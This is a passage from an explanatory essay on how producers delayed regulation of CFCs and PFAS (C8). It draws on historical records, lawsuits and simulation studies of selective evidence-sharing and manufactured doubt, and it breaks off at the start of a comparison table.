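In 1980, the EPA proposed extending the controls to other uses, such as refrigeration. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan, and the EPA did not carry it out. Dugoua (2023) writes in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that industry blocked the plan. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the lobbying was necessary, because the public had lost interest after the aerosol ban and the new Reagan administration disliked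 regulation.

The science also moved in the industry's favour. In a 1981 submission to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the chemical industry pointed out that in one year new data had lowered the predicted ozone loss from about 10% to about 6%. The National Academy's own estimate also fell, to 2–4% by 1983. An honest scientist could have recommended waiting, so the producers probably deserve less blame for these years than the lead and cigarette companies do for theirs.

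DuPont spent about $70 million on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). It stopped the work around 1981, once the threat of regulation receded, which made a later correction harder.

### From the ozone hole to the phase-out

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but contained no controls. Two months later, three British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and researchers argued over whether chlorine or something natural was causing it.

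By mid-1986, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in their use in aerosols. That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began modelling what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Nearly every scenario ended in significant ozone loss. In September, the Alliance came out in favour of international limits, and DuPont announced its own support.

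DuPont's statement still denied that current emissions posed any immediate hazard. But it said that it would be "prudent to limit" emissions because scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might need decades to do so. DuPont had used uncertainty in 1975 as a reason to wait, and its new position shifted part of the burden of proof to those defending CFCs by treating uncertainty as a reason to act.

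Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their CFC production and imports from 1986 levels by 1998, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, says in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that American producers had cautiously accepted something like a freeze but "screamed bloody murder" at the deeper cuts.

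Within weeks of the signing, measurements from aircraft over Antarctica tied the hole to chlorine. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. In 1990, governments strengthened the Protocol to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995.

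### Did the evidence persuade DuPont?

DuPont has always attributed its 1988 decision to phase out CFCs to the Ozone Trends Panel's findings, including in testimony to Congress in 2007, and the timing fits. One of its managers had earlier testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that nobody needed to discuss them, because management had already committed to substitutes in 1986.

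The evidence in 1986 was weaker than it later became. Researchers had not yet explained the ozone hole, and DuPont maintained that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone. European producers could read the same studies, but the French company Atochem opposed the Montreal Protocol until the end of the negotiations. Better evidence therefore cannot fully explain why DuPont changed its position before its rivals.

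### Did DuPont already have a substitute?

A popular explanation is that DuPont backed the treaty because it expected to profit from CFC substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe make a careful version of this case. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill or capital to make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on regulation. Limits could also raise the price of the remaining CFCs. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a DuPont manager says that companies in this industry make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

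Parson argues that governments agreed to the 50% cuts in CFCs before substitutes had been proved viable. He told Grist that DuPont had concluded in 1979 that every alternative had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and needed ten years of research. DuPont gave the EPA the same assessment in 1986, because it had done no more work since. The advances that proved the substitutes viable began in 1988.

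Dugoua used patents to test whether companies had been hiding a breakthrough in CFC substitutes before the Montreal Protocol. She compared the number of American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes with the number on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patenting on the substitutes was flat before 1987, and the Protocol then increased it by 135% to 400%, depending on the method. The increase was gradual, whereas companies hiding a breakthrough should have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty was signed.

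The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. disagrees with Parson. In Dialogue Earth, he points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a, the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. In *Lost in ozone again* (2011), a blog post about the dispute, a lawyer who lobbied for the car repair trade in 1987 recalls that the trade knew substitutes existed, and that they would cost more and probably work slightly less well.

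The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Turning a patented process into a working factory takes years, and in 1986 DuPont estimated that it needed about five for toxicity tests, new plants and redesigned equipment. It had no product ready to sell, but it knew which molecules to work on and had good reason to think it could develop them faster than most competitors.

Even so, the prospect of selling substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, because DuPont fought the EPA's 1980 proposal, which would also have created a market for them.

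### Fear of American rules, and of lawsuits

By 1986, DuPont had more reason to think regulation was coming. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe write that Steed and the Alliance's director believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

After the United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978, European companies kept selling them for that use, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. DuPont therefore knew that rules applying only to Americans could hurt its business, while a treaty would bind the Europeans too. Its 1986 statement asked for a UN agreement and for any further American rules to be consistent with it. This is the best explanation of why an American company moved first, and why it asked for international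 limits in particular.

Little evidence suggests that DuPont feared lawsuits. Maxwell and Briscoe do not mention liability as a motive, although they relied partly on help from DuPont officials, who had no reason to volunteer it. Lawsuits would also have been a weak threat, because a person with skin cancer could hardly prove that missing ozone, rather than ordinary sunshine, had caused the cancer, let alone whose CFCs had destroyed the ozone. Asbestos workers, by contrast, could often name the products they had handled.

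### When a beneficiary stops resisting

DuPont stopped resisting CFC regulation once it expected the rules to come anyway and thought it could make money under them. It had resisted when only one of these conditions held. In 1980 it had some prospect of selling substitutes but little fear of regulation. The aerosol ban was a real threat, but it came too quickly for DuPont to develop a replacement propellant. General Motors had similarly turned against leaded petrol once its catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel.

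On this account, evidence mattered mainly because it made regulation likely. The ozone hole alarmed the public and the EPA before anyone had explained it, and that alarm left DuPont with less to gain from opposing regulation.

Customers also had little reason to object. CFCs were not addictive, and they made up such a small part of the price of a refrigerator that even a much more expensive substitute barely affected what a household paid.

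DuPont's reversal was narrow. It opposed limits on HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone but still contain chlorine, because it planned to sell them. In January 1990, it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. The following year, it urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and production ended six months before the date DuPont had warned about. The company also behaved very differently over C8, a fluorochemical it used to make Teflon.

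### What faster action would have achieved

Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, modelled a world that began replacing CFCs in 1975. Ozone-destroying chlorine over the middle latitudes would have peaked about 20% lower, and the ozone layer would have recovered about 20 years sooner. CFCs released before anyone knew of the danger would still have caused an Antarctic ozone hole, though a smaller one.

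The study assumes that the whole world would have acted at once and includes some methods that companies announced only in the late 1980s. Its estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on what faster action could have achieved by these means than to a likely outcome. McFarland, the former DuPont scientist, co-wrote the study, which does not call the actual delay unreasonable.

### The four dates

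These dates are for the United States.

| | CFCs |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1974 |
| Strong independent evidence | 1988 |
| First binding control | 1978 |
| Full correction | 1996 for new production, with a few exemptions |

As with leaded petrol, the first control came before the evidence was strong. A reader who finds the National Academy's 1976 report convincing could date the strong evidence 12 years earlier, but the Academy's later, much lower estimates show that the question was still unsettled.

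The process took 22 years, compared with 74 for leaded petrol. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop making CFCs. Old refrigerators and foam still leak them, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about the middle of this century. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of one common CFC rose after 2012, and researchers traced the increase to unreported production.

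## PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals with bonds between carbon and fluorine. Since the 1940s, manufacturers have used them in products such as frying pans, fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam because they resist water, grease and heat. The carbon–fluorine bond is so strong that PFAS hardly break down in soil, water or the human body, which is why people call them "forever chemicals".

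DuPont and 3M were the main American producers of PFAS. DuPont bought a PFAS known as C8 (perfluorooctanoic acid, or PFOA) from 3M and used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. C8 acts like a soap, keeping Teflon particles evenly spread through water as they form. The plant released C8 into the air and the Ohio River, and the chemical reached local drinking water. 3M also made a closely related chemical, PFOS, for Scotchgard fabric protector and firefighting foam.

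### What the companies knew

DuPont's dispute over CFCs took place in public, but much of the early evidence on C8 stayed in company files. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, obtained some of those files. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) read all 39 documents in his collection, dated 1961 to 2006. They compared these documents with 595 published papers from 1940 to 2002, found through a database search. Only 66 of the papers were from before 1980. They also checked each document for six methods that other industries had used to influence science.

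The documents record a series of warnings:

- In 1961, DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that chemicals used to disperse Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses.
- In 1970, a DuPont employee noted that the company's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested".
- In 1978, a company doctor found borderline-high liver tests in 60% of 31 exposed workers. When two laboratories later disagreed about what counted as normal, DuPont chose the more permissive range.
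- In 1979, the laboratory reported that two dogs had died two days after swallowing a single dose of a C8 salt.

In 1981, DuPont moved women out of work that exposed them to C8. Research on rats had linked the chemical to eye defects in fetuses. Of eight pregnancies among exposed workers, two had produced babies with eye defects, and a third baby had PFAS in its umbilical cord blood. DuPont presented the move as a precaution and told employees it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company.

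Gaber and colleagues go too far when they call the move a covert admission of harm, because eight pregnancies cannot establish a cause and a careful employer might have acted on the rat results alone. Independent researchers later found no probable link between C8 and birth defects, according to a table compiled by the Environmental Working Group (EWG), which campaigns against PFAS. DuPont still withheld information its workers needed to judge the risk for themselves.

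Gaber and colleagues give two figures, forty years and at least 21 years, for how long the companies knew of the dangers before the public did. The shorter one is easier to defend. The 1970 note seems to describe short-term poisoning, not harm from years of small doses. Some information was also public in the 1980s. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a report of fluorochemicals in workers' blood, though it concluded that they had caused no illness. By 1989, outside researchers were warning that C8 "may represent a severe health risk".

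Other important results stayed hidden for longer. *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (Grandjean, 2018) describes a 1978 study in which C8 damaged the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes of monkeys, a sign of harm to the immune system. In a parallel study of PFOS, monkeys died at every dose. The EPA did not receive the reports until 2000.

### Silence and doubt

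The documents contained evidence of four of the six methods, mainly the suppression of unfavourable findings. The companies also distorted discussion of the risks, for example by preparing a talk for employees in 1980 that compared C8's toxicity to that of table salt. But Gaber and colleagues found no sign in this archive that the companies had paid for favourable research, and concluded that the companies had kept quiet about the risks more than they had created doubt about them.

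Secrecy delays the start of a scientific dispute because outside scientists cannot repeat or debate an experiment they have never heard of. DuPont had little reason to pay for competing studies while the animal results stayed in its files. Manufactured doubt becomes useful once outsiders have their own evidence, because it prolongs the dispute.

The remedies differ too. A law that forces companies to disclose their results works against secrecy, but it does little to stop them from hiring experts to dispute public results.

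A collection of 39 documents from lawsuits cannot show that the companies never funded favourable research. Gaber and colleagues list a 1996 study, funded by 3M, in which a researcher found no liver disease in exposed workers, although some had abnormal liver enzymes. The same researcher had reported in a 1992 thesis that workers with more PFAS in their blood had fewer white blood cells. Grandjean, who was an expert witness against 3M, says that a draft paper on the blood cells never appeared in a journal, and quotes a company note about working with the researcher on "some of the wording". This looks like a small case of biased production, but the note does not prove that 3M stopped publication.

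### The C8 Science Panel

Lawsuits ended much of the secrecy. In the late 1990s, Bilott sued DuPont on behalf of Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying. The case revealed that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing C8. It also gave the EPA grounds to pursue the company for withholding information that the Toxic Substances Control Act required it to report. In 2005, DuPont settled without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend about $6.2 million on environmental projects. The total was less than 2% of its annual revenue from products that depended on C8.

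Local residents brought a class action over their drinking water. Under a settlement that a court approved in February 2005, DuPont paid for research by three independent epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel. The panel had to decide which diseases had a "probable link" to C8, meaning that a connection was more likely than not among the residents.

The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) describes the Panel's method. In 2005 and 2006, a health project measured C8 in the blood of 69,030 people. The Panel estimated past exposure from the plant's emissions, wind, river flow and people's addresses, then looked for disease among 32,254 residents and workers. The table compares the risk in each quarter of the exposure range with the risk in the lowest quarter.

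| Exposure to C8 | Kidney cancer | Testicular cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second quarter | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Third quarter | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Highest quarter | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The Panel found a probable link to kidney and testicular cancer but acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence. Only 19 testicular cancers had medical confirmation. No new cases appeared after the blood tests, when the Panel would have expected about five. The kidney result also became less clear when the Panel left out the ten years of exposure before each diagnosis. This is reasonable evidence for "more likely than not", but far weaker than the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

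Between December 2011 and October 2012, the Panel also linked C8 to thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link to many other conditions, including diabetes and stroke.

DuPont had agreed in advance to be bound by the Panel's findings. According to *The C8 Science Panel*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler, DuPont could not deny in the residents' trials that C8 can cause the six diseases. In 2017, more than 3,500 claims were settled for $670.7 million. The lead industry had also paid for most of the research on its product, but its own scientist, Robert Kehoe, ran the laboratory. DuPont paid for the Panel but did not control it, and had much less to gain from disputing the results.

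### Exponent and Gradient

The agreement did not bind 3M. *Protecting Public Health in the Face of Real and Manufactured Scientific Uncertainty* (Michaels, 2022), by David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, describes the work of the producers' consultants. In 2014, after the Panel had reported, the consultancy Exponent published a review for 3M that concluded that studies of people did not support a causal link between cancer and either C8 or PFOS. An Exponent scientist made a similar argument in 2017 as 3M's expert in a lawsuit brought by Minnesota.

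Exponent and the Panel disagreed partly because they required different levels of proof. The Panel asked whether a link was more likely than not, while Exponent asked whether the evidence supported causation, a stricter standard that favoured 3M. Someone could therefore accept the Panel's cancer findings and still think causation unproven.

In a 2016 draft review, the National Toxicology Program, a US government research body, concluded that C8 and PFOS were "presumed" to harm the human immune system, its second-highest rating. In 3M's *Comments Regarding the Systematic Review of Immunotoxicity* (2016), another consultancy, Gradient, called the analysis biased and asked for a lower rating.

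Some of Gradient's criticism was sound. The Program had put statistically significant results in its main tables and other results at the end. It had also accepted that the key animal studies of C8 were probably prone to bias, but argued that larger doses clearly had larger effects. Gradient replied that only one of the seven studies showed this clearly in animals that were not generally ill. Yet Gradient accepted the Program's ratings of the human evidence on C8, even though it accused the Program in its summary of analysing that evidence in a biased way.

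The final version of the National Toxicology Program's *Immunotoxicity Associated with Exposure to Perfluorooctanoic Acid or Perfluorooctane Sulfonate* (2016) kept the "presumed" rating. Grandjean's own research supports that rating. In 2012, his team reported that children with twice the exposure had up to 50% fewer antibodies after routine vaccinations.

The payments alone do not prove that 3M manufactured doubt, but *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* quotes internal industry documents about a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS, which is some evidence of intent.

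3M rejects the charge that it denied established harm. Denise Rutherford (2019), a senior vice-president, acknowledged "links and associations" in testimony to Congress, but said nobody had shown that PFAS harm people at the levels found in the environment. In written answers, she cited government reviews that had also not found cause and effect. She appealed to guidelines by Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer.

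3M was still making this argument to the EPA in 2025. A memo from Dowling (2025), 3M's head of US government affairs, cited a newer and larger study that found no increase in kidney cancer with C8. In 2023, however, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified C8 as carcinogenic to humans, based mainly on animal experiments and evidence about how the chemical acts in the body. The dispute over cancer is therefore partly genuine, and the case against the producers is stronger when it concerns their earlier decades of secrecy.

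### Phase-outs and drinking-water limits

3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and C8, and ended PFOS production in 2002. Rutherford attributed the decision to the discovery that the chemicals were widespread and that they built up in the body, but denied that the chemicals had harmed anyone's health. American manufacturers eliminated C8 from their emissions and products by the end of 2015, under a voluntary programme. In December 2022, 3M pledged to stop making PFAS altogether.

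In April 2024, the EPA set the first national drinking-water limits for PFAS, capping C8 and PFOS at 4 parts per trillion each. *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs*, by the law firm MG+M, describes this as the lowest level that laboratories can reliably detect. The agency also limited four other PFAS, including GenX, the chemical that replaced C8 in making Teflon. In 2002, a consultancy that West Virginia hired on DuPont's recommendation proposed a safe level for C8 of 150 parts per billion, which is 37,500 times the 2024 limit.

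Water utilities, the National Association of Manufacturers, and Chemours, which took over DuPont's Teflon business, challenged the rule in court. In May 2026, the EPA proposed to keep the limits on C8 and PFOS but let water systems apply to extend their compliance deadline by two years, to 2031. It also proposed to remove the limits on the other four, arguing that the previous administration had adopted them unlawfully.

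In January, the court had refused the EPA's request to strike down those four limits. It heard the main case on 18 September, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. The EPA had not finalised either proposal by 21 November, as Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, so the 2024 rule still applied.

### What else slowed the correction

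American law let companies sell chemicals without first proving them safe. Grandjean criticises what the US National Research Council called the "untested chemicals assumption", the habit of treating a substance as harmless until shown otherwise. This lets a producer keep selling a chemical if it hides evidence of harm. The Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to report evidence of substantial risk, but the EPA could hardly enforce this when it did not know what the companies had found.

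Scientists outside the industry also struggled to measure PFAS. In 1968, a researcher found an unknown fluorine compound in human blood but could not identify it or its source. Rutherford said that 3M learned how widespread C8 and PFOS were only when its methods improved in the 1990s. That may be true of the general population, but *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* reports that 3M's researchers had already found both chemicals in fish in the 1970s. If 3M had published those results, other scientists would have known what to look for.

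Regulators were slow even after the secrecy ended. The EPA had the monkey study from 2000, but Grandjean found no reference to it in the agency's 2009 health advisories. Those advisories allowed 400 parts per trillion of C8 in drinking water, 100 times the 2024 limit.

The victims of PFAS were also hard to identify. Investigators could trace mesothelioma to asbestos because the disease is otherwise rare, but high cholesterol and kidney cancer have many causes, and a doctor could not tell which patients were ill because of C8. Nearly everyone had some PFAS in their blood, so researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison. This was part of the reason officials at first set aside Grandjean's calculations of a safe level.

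### The four dates

These dates are for C8 in the United States.

| | C8 |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1970 inside DuPont; 1989 in public |
| Strong independent evidence | 2012 |
| First binding control | 2024 |
| Full correction | Not reached |

The 19 years between the two warnings roughly measure how long secrecy delayed the start of public debate. The second date is based on counting the C8 Science Panel as independent, because DuPont funded it but did not control it. A reader who objects to that funding could use 2016 instead, when the National Toxicology Program finished its review.

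The third date is for federal limits only, and some states acted sooner. In 2020, the EPA required companies to seek its review before resuming abandoned uses of C8, but this did little to restrict uses that were still going on. Water systems have until at least 2029 to meet the 2024 limits.

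## How selected evidence misleads people who reason well

Keeping results secret stops working once outside scientists publish their own, but a producer can still influence which of those results people hear about. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models to find out when this is enough to mislead them, even if nobody falsifies anything.

### The simulation

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a group of scientists, some policymakers and a propagandist. The scientists compare two actions. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In the tobacco case, A might stand for leaving cigarettes alone and B for acting against them.

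The simulation runs in rounds:

1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better.
2. Scientists who think B is probably better test it a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
3. The scientists update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. They follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
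4. The policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical, giving B a 25% chance on average, and apply the same rule to the results of the scientists they listen to.
5. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those that make B look worse than A.

The rounds continue until every scientist is more than 99% sure of B or all of them have given up on it. Weatherall and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and looked at the runs in which the scientists found the truth.

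Without a propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. Adding one made the policymakers nearly certain of the falsehood in many versions of the model, even as the scientists became nearly certain of the truth. This happened, for example, when B succeeded 55% of the time, each of 20 scientists ran ten trials a round, and the policymakers listened to few of the scientists.

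### A worked example

Suppose B really succeeds 60% of the time, and the only other possibility is 40%. Twenty scientists each publish a study of ten trials. By Bayes' rule, a study with *s* successes multiplies the odds in favour of the true rate by 1.5^(2*s* − 10). A typical study has six successes and multiplies the odds by 2.25, while a study with four successes multiplies them by 0.44.

Each study has about a 17% chance of showing four or fewer successes, so about three of the 20 will. A policymaker who starts out 40% confident in the truth hears only from the propagandist, who passes on three studies with exactly four successes each.

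| What the policymaker hears | Odds for the truth | Belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.67 | 40% |
| One study | 0.30 | 23% |
| Two studies | 0.13 | 12% |
| Three studies | 0.06 | 6% |
| All 20 studies instead (120 successes in 200 trials) | About 7 million | Over 99.9999% |

All three studies are real, and the policymaker does the arithmetic correctly but wrongly treats the studies as a fair sample. Someone who knew there were 20 studies, and that the propagandist had passed on every unfavourable one, would draw the opposite conclusion. If B succeeded only 40% of the time, about 13 of the 20 studies would have shown four or fewer successes, so finding only three is strong evidence that B works.

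The simulated policymakers reason well about the results they receive but ignore how those results reached them. Real officials can be more suspicious, but they rarely know how many studies a lobbyist has left out. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could allow for filtered evidence when they update their beliefs, but warn that some seemingly sensible ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a group permanently polarised.

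### What decides who wins

Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war. In each round, the scientists' evidence tends to raise a policymaker's belief in the truth, and the propagandist's selection tends to lower it. In the worked example, one typical study cancels out one with four successes. Some of the studies the propagandist can find will be more misleading than that, so the policymaker would need to hear directly from about five of the 20 scientists for belief in the truth to rise on average.

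The propagandist does better when A and B differ only slightly or when studies are small, because more studies then favor the worse option by chance. If two scientists ran 100 trials each, instead of 20 scientists running ten each, there would be only about a 3% chance that either study showed fewer than half successes, so the propagandist would almost always have nothing to share. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones.

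A larger scientific community can make matters worse if policymakers have time to listen to only a few scientists, because each additional scientist mainly gives the propagandist more results to choose from. A long scientific debate often keeps scientists from settling too early on a wrong answer, but it can also do harm by giving more time to a propagandist who is already winning.

In a second version, called biased production, the propagandist runs honest trials but publishes only the results unfavourable to B. This works best when the studies are as small as possible. If B succeeds 60% of the time, a propagandist with enough money for 1,000 trials could call each one a study and publish about 400 failures and no successes. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving nothing to publish.

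For a sponsor, selective sharing is often a better strategy than biased production, especially when many scientists are working on a difficult question. It costs little because other people pay for the research, and nobody can dismiss the results as industry science. Independent research also gives the sponsor more results to choose from, whereas biased studies would have to compete with that research. A sponsor would have more reason to run its own studies in a small field, where there are few independent results to share.

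The tobacco industry used both. In 1954, its research committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. A later industry newsletter for doctors and researchers ran stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men", according to David Michaels, whose account the National Academies record.

Selection can cause delay even when nobody intends it. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist, the policymakers' only source, who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. The Fairness Doctrine imposed a similar rule on American broadcasters from 1949 to 1987, and the tobacco industry invoked it to get airtime for its side.

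### From the simulation to the tobacco case

The simulation shows that selective sharing can keep policymakers mistaken even after scientists have found the truth. Weatherall and colleagues accept that the model alone cannot show this happened with tobacco. They argue that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reasons to think the industry's strategy was an important cause of the delay.

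But mistaken belief is the only obstacle to action in the simulation, which leaves out addiction, tobacco tax revenue and campaign donations. The model therefore cannot estimate how many years of the real delay came from mistaken belief rather than from these other causes.

The simulation also fits the dispute over second-hand smoke much better than the dispute over smoking itself, because second-hand smoke had a far smaller effect on lung cancer. The effect of smoking was so large, and the follow-up studies were so big, that few honest results would have suggested smoking was harmless. That may be one reason the companies relied so heavily on sound research into other causes of cancer, a tactic the simulation doesn't include.

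### Choosing the scientists

A sponsor can also choose among scientists rather than results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies did this with medicines for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could make some patients worse. His group therefore judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged it by whether heartbeats became more regular, which took days or weeks.

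The companies funded the researchers who used the quick test. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after working with the industry. The funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and the quick test became standard. In 1989, a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite one estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

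Holman and Bruner call this *industrial selection*. To check that it could work without corrupting anyone, they simulated 20 scientists comparing a harmful drug with no treatment. Each scientist's method made the drug look somewhat better or worse than it was. A company paid for extra trials by the scientists whose methods made the drug look good enough. Those scientists then had more influence on their colleagues and trained more newcomers, who copied their methods. The community became less likely to reach the truth, although the money had changed nobody's mind. The effect depended on the scientists starting with different methods.

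Public funding made the bias worse when it went to the most productive scientists, because the company had paid for some of that productivity. Public funding reduced the bias when the funder ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants. This would be hard to do, since reviewers would have to disregard published papers that might be good.

The tobacco companies' choice of the geneticist Clarence Cook Little to direct their science programme fits this pattern. They also supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linking asbestos to lung cancer let them point to another cause of the disease.

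Industrial selection may also explain part of the funding effect. DeSmog's *Industry-Linked Studies Disproportionately Advocate Meat Consumption* (2026) reports that the odds of reaching conclusions that favour meat were 16 times as high for industry-linked studies as for other studies.

### When industry stops paying for doubt

Creating doubt costs money, so a company has to decide how much to spend on it. The economists Bramoullé and Orset modelled this choice in *Manufacturing Doubt* (2015) for an industry whose pollution may be harmful. Their model assumes a *populist* government, which sets the pollution limit according to what citizens believe rather than what scientists believe. The industry can pay for reports that its pollution is harmless, and citizens mistake each report for an independent experiment.

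If scientists put the probability of harm at *p* and the industry buys *m* reports, the citizens' odds on harm are:

*p* / (1 − *p*) ÷ φ^*m*

Here φ is a number greater than 1 that measures how convincing one experiment is. Each report therefore divides the citizens' odds by the same amount.

In Bramoullé and Orset's main numerical example, the industry's best policy has three stages:

| Scientists' belief in harm | What the industry does | Citizens' belief in harm |
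|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Buys no reports | Same as the scientists' |
| 30% to 97% | Buys enough reports to hold citizens at 30% | 30% |
| Above 97% | Stops buying | Same as the scientists' |

In the first stage, citizens worry too little for reassuring them to be worth what it would cost the industry. In the second, the industry spends more as scientists become more certain. By the formula, keeping citizens only 30% sure takes about five times as many reports when scientists are 97% sure as when they are 50% sure. Beyond that point, the first few reports would barely affect citizens, and buying enough to reassure them would cost more than the industry gained. The industry then stops buying reports all at once, so a tiny change in the science makes public belief jump from 30% to 97%.

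This could explain why some companies and public opinion change suddenly. It doesn't explain the cigarette makers well, because they disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer for decades after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. The model leaves out their other uses for doubt, such as defending against lawsuits and reassuring smokers. DuPont, by contrast, backed limits on CFCs in 1986, when the science was still far from certain.

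The model also leaves out ordinary lobbying. Bramoullé and Orset suspect that an industry would lobby much more once creating doubt was no longer profitable. The asbestos producers' lobbying of the White House budget office in 1984 looks somewhat like this shift.

A populist government benefits when citizens feel safe, even if they are wrong, so it may also fund too little research, or fund some in the hope that the results leave room for doubt. Bramoullé and Orset found that an independent funding agency reduces the damage. When scientists start out 90% sure of harm, society gets about 10% of the best achievable welfare if the government controls research funding, and about 53% if an independent agency does. This result looks more hopeful than Holman and Bruner's, but Bramoullé and Orset assume that all the scientists use unbiased methods.

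The form of regulation may matter too. Bramoullé and Orset (2018) identify a condition under which an industry spreads more doubt when facing an emissions tax than when facing direct limits.

### Messages tested on real people

The people in these models follow formulas. Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2022), in *Manufacturing doubt*, tested real industry-sponsored messages in five randomised trials with members of an online survey panel. The messages used "alternative causation" arguments, which draw attention to other possible causes of a harm. A conference abstract of the trials, *Merchants of Doubt*, lists the five topics:

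- smoking and lung cancer
- alcohol and breast cancer
- alcohol and harm in pregnancy
- sugary drinks and obesity
- fossil fuels and climate change

In each trial, participants read a message from either one of four industry-funded organisations or one of four independent ones. Across the five trials, 3,284 people read an industry message and 3,297 read an independent one. The researchers then compared how many people in each group were either unsure whether the product increased the risk or certain that it did not.

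The odds of giving one of those answers were 1.6 times as high among people who read an industry message as among those who read an independent one (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). For example, if 30% of the people who read independent messages answered this way, about 41% of those who read industry messages would. Most of the difference came from people who said they were unsure, rather than from people who had become convinced that the product was safe.

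Random assignment makes it very likely that the messages caused the difference. But the trials compared industry messages with independent ones, so the pooled result cannot show how much of the difference came from industry messages creating doubt and how much from independent messages removing it. The trials also measured what people said they believed, which may have little effect on how they vote or what they buy.

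Prior knowledge partly protected people. The odds ratio was 2.24 among those who said they knew little or nothing about the topic, 1.85 among those who considered themselves moderately knowledgeable, and 1.28 among those who considered themselves very or extremely knowledgeable.

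## How much of the delay the producers caused

In the trials, industry messages left people less sure that products were harmful, but public uncertainty is only one reason for a late law. To work out how much delay producers caused, a historian has to estimate when correction would have come if they had published what they knew and had not fought the evidence or the rules. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the case of cigarettes. Smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies gave politicians a lot of money. Rules on smoking might have come slowly even if nobody had misled the public about the science. (The donations were also the producers' doing, so only the habit counts as an independent cause.)

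### The cases side by side

These dates are for the United States, and the asbestos dates are for cancer.

| | First credible warning | Strong independent evidence | First binding control | Full correction | When producers had most influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
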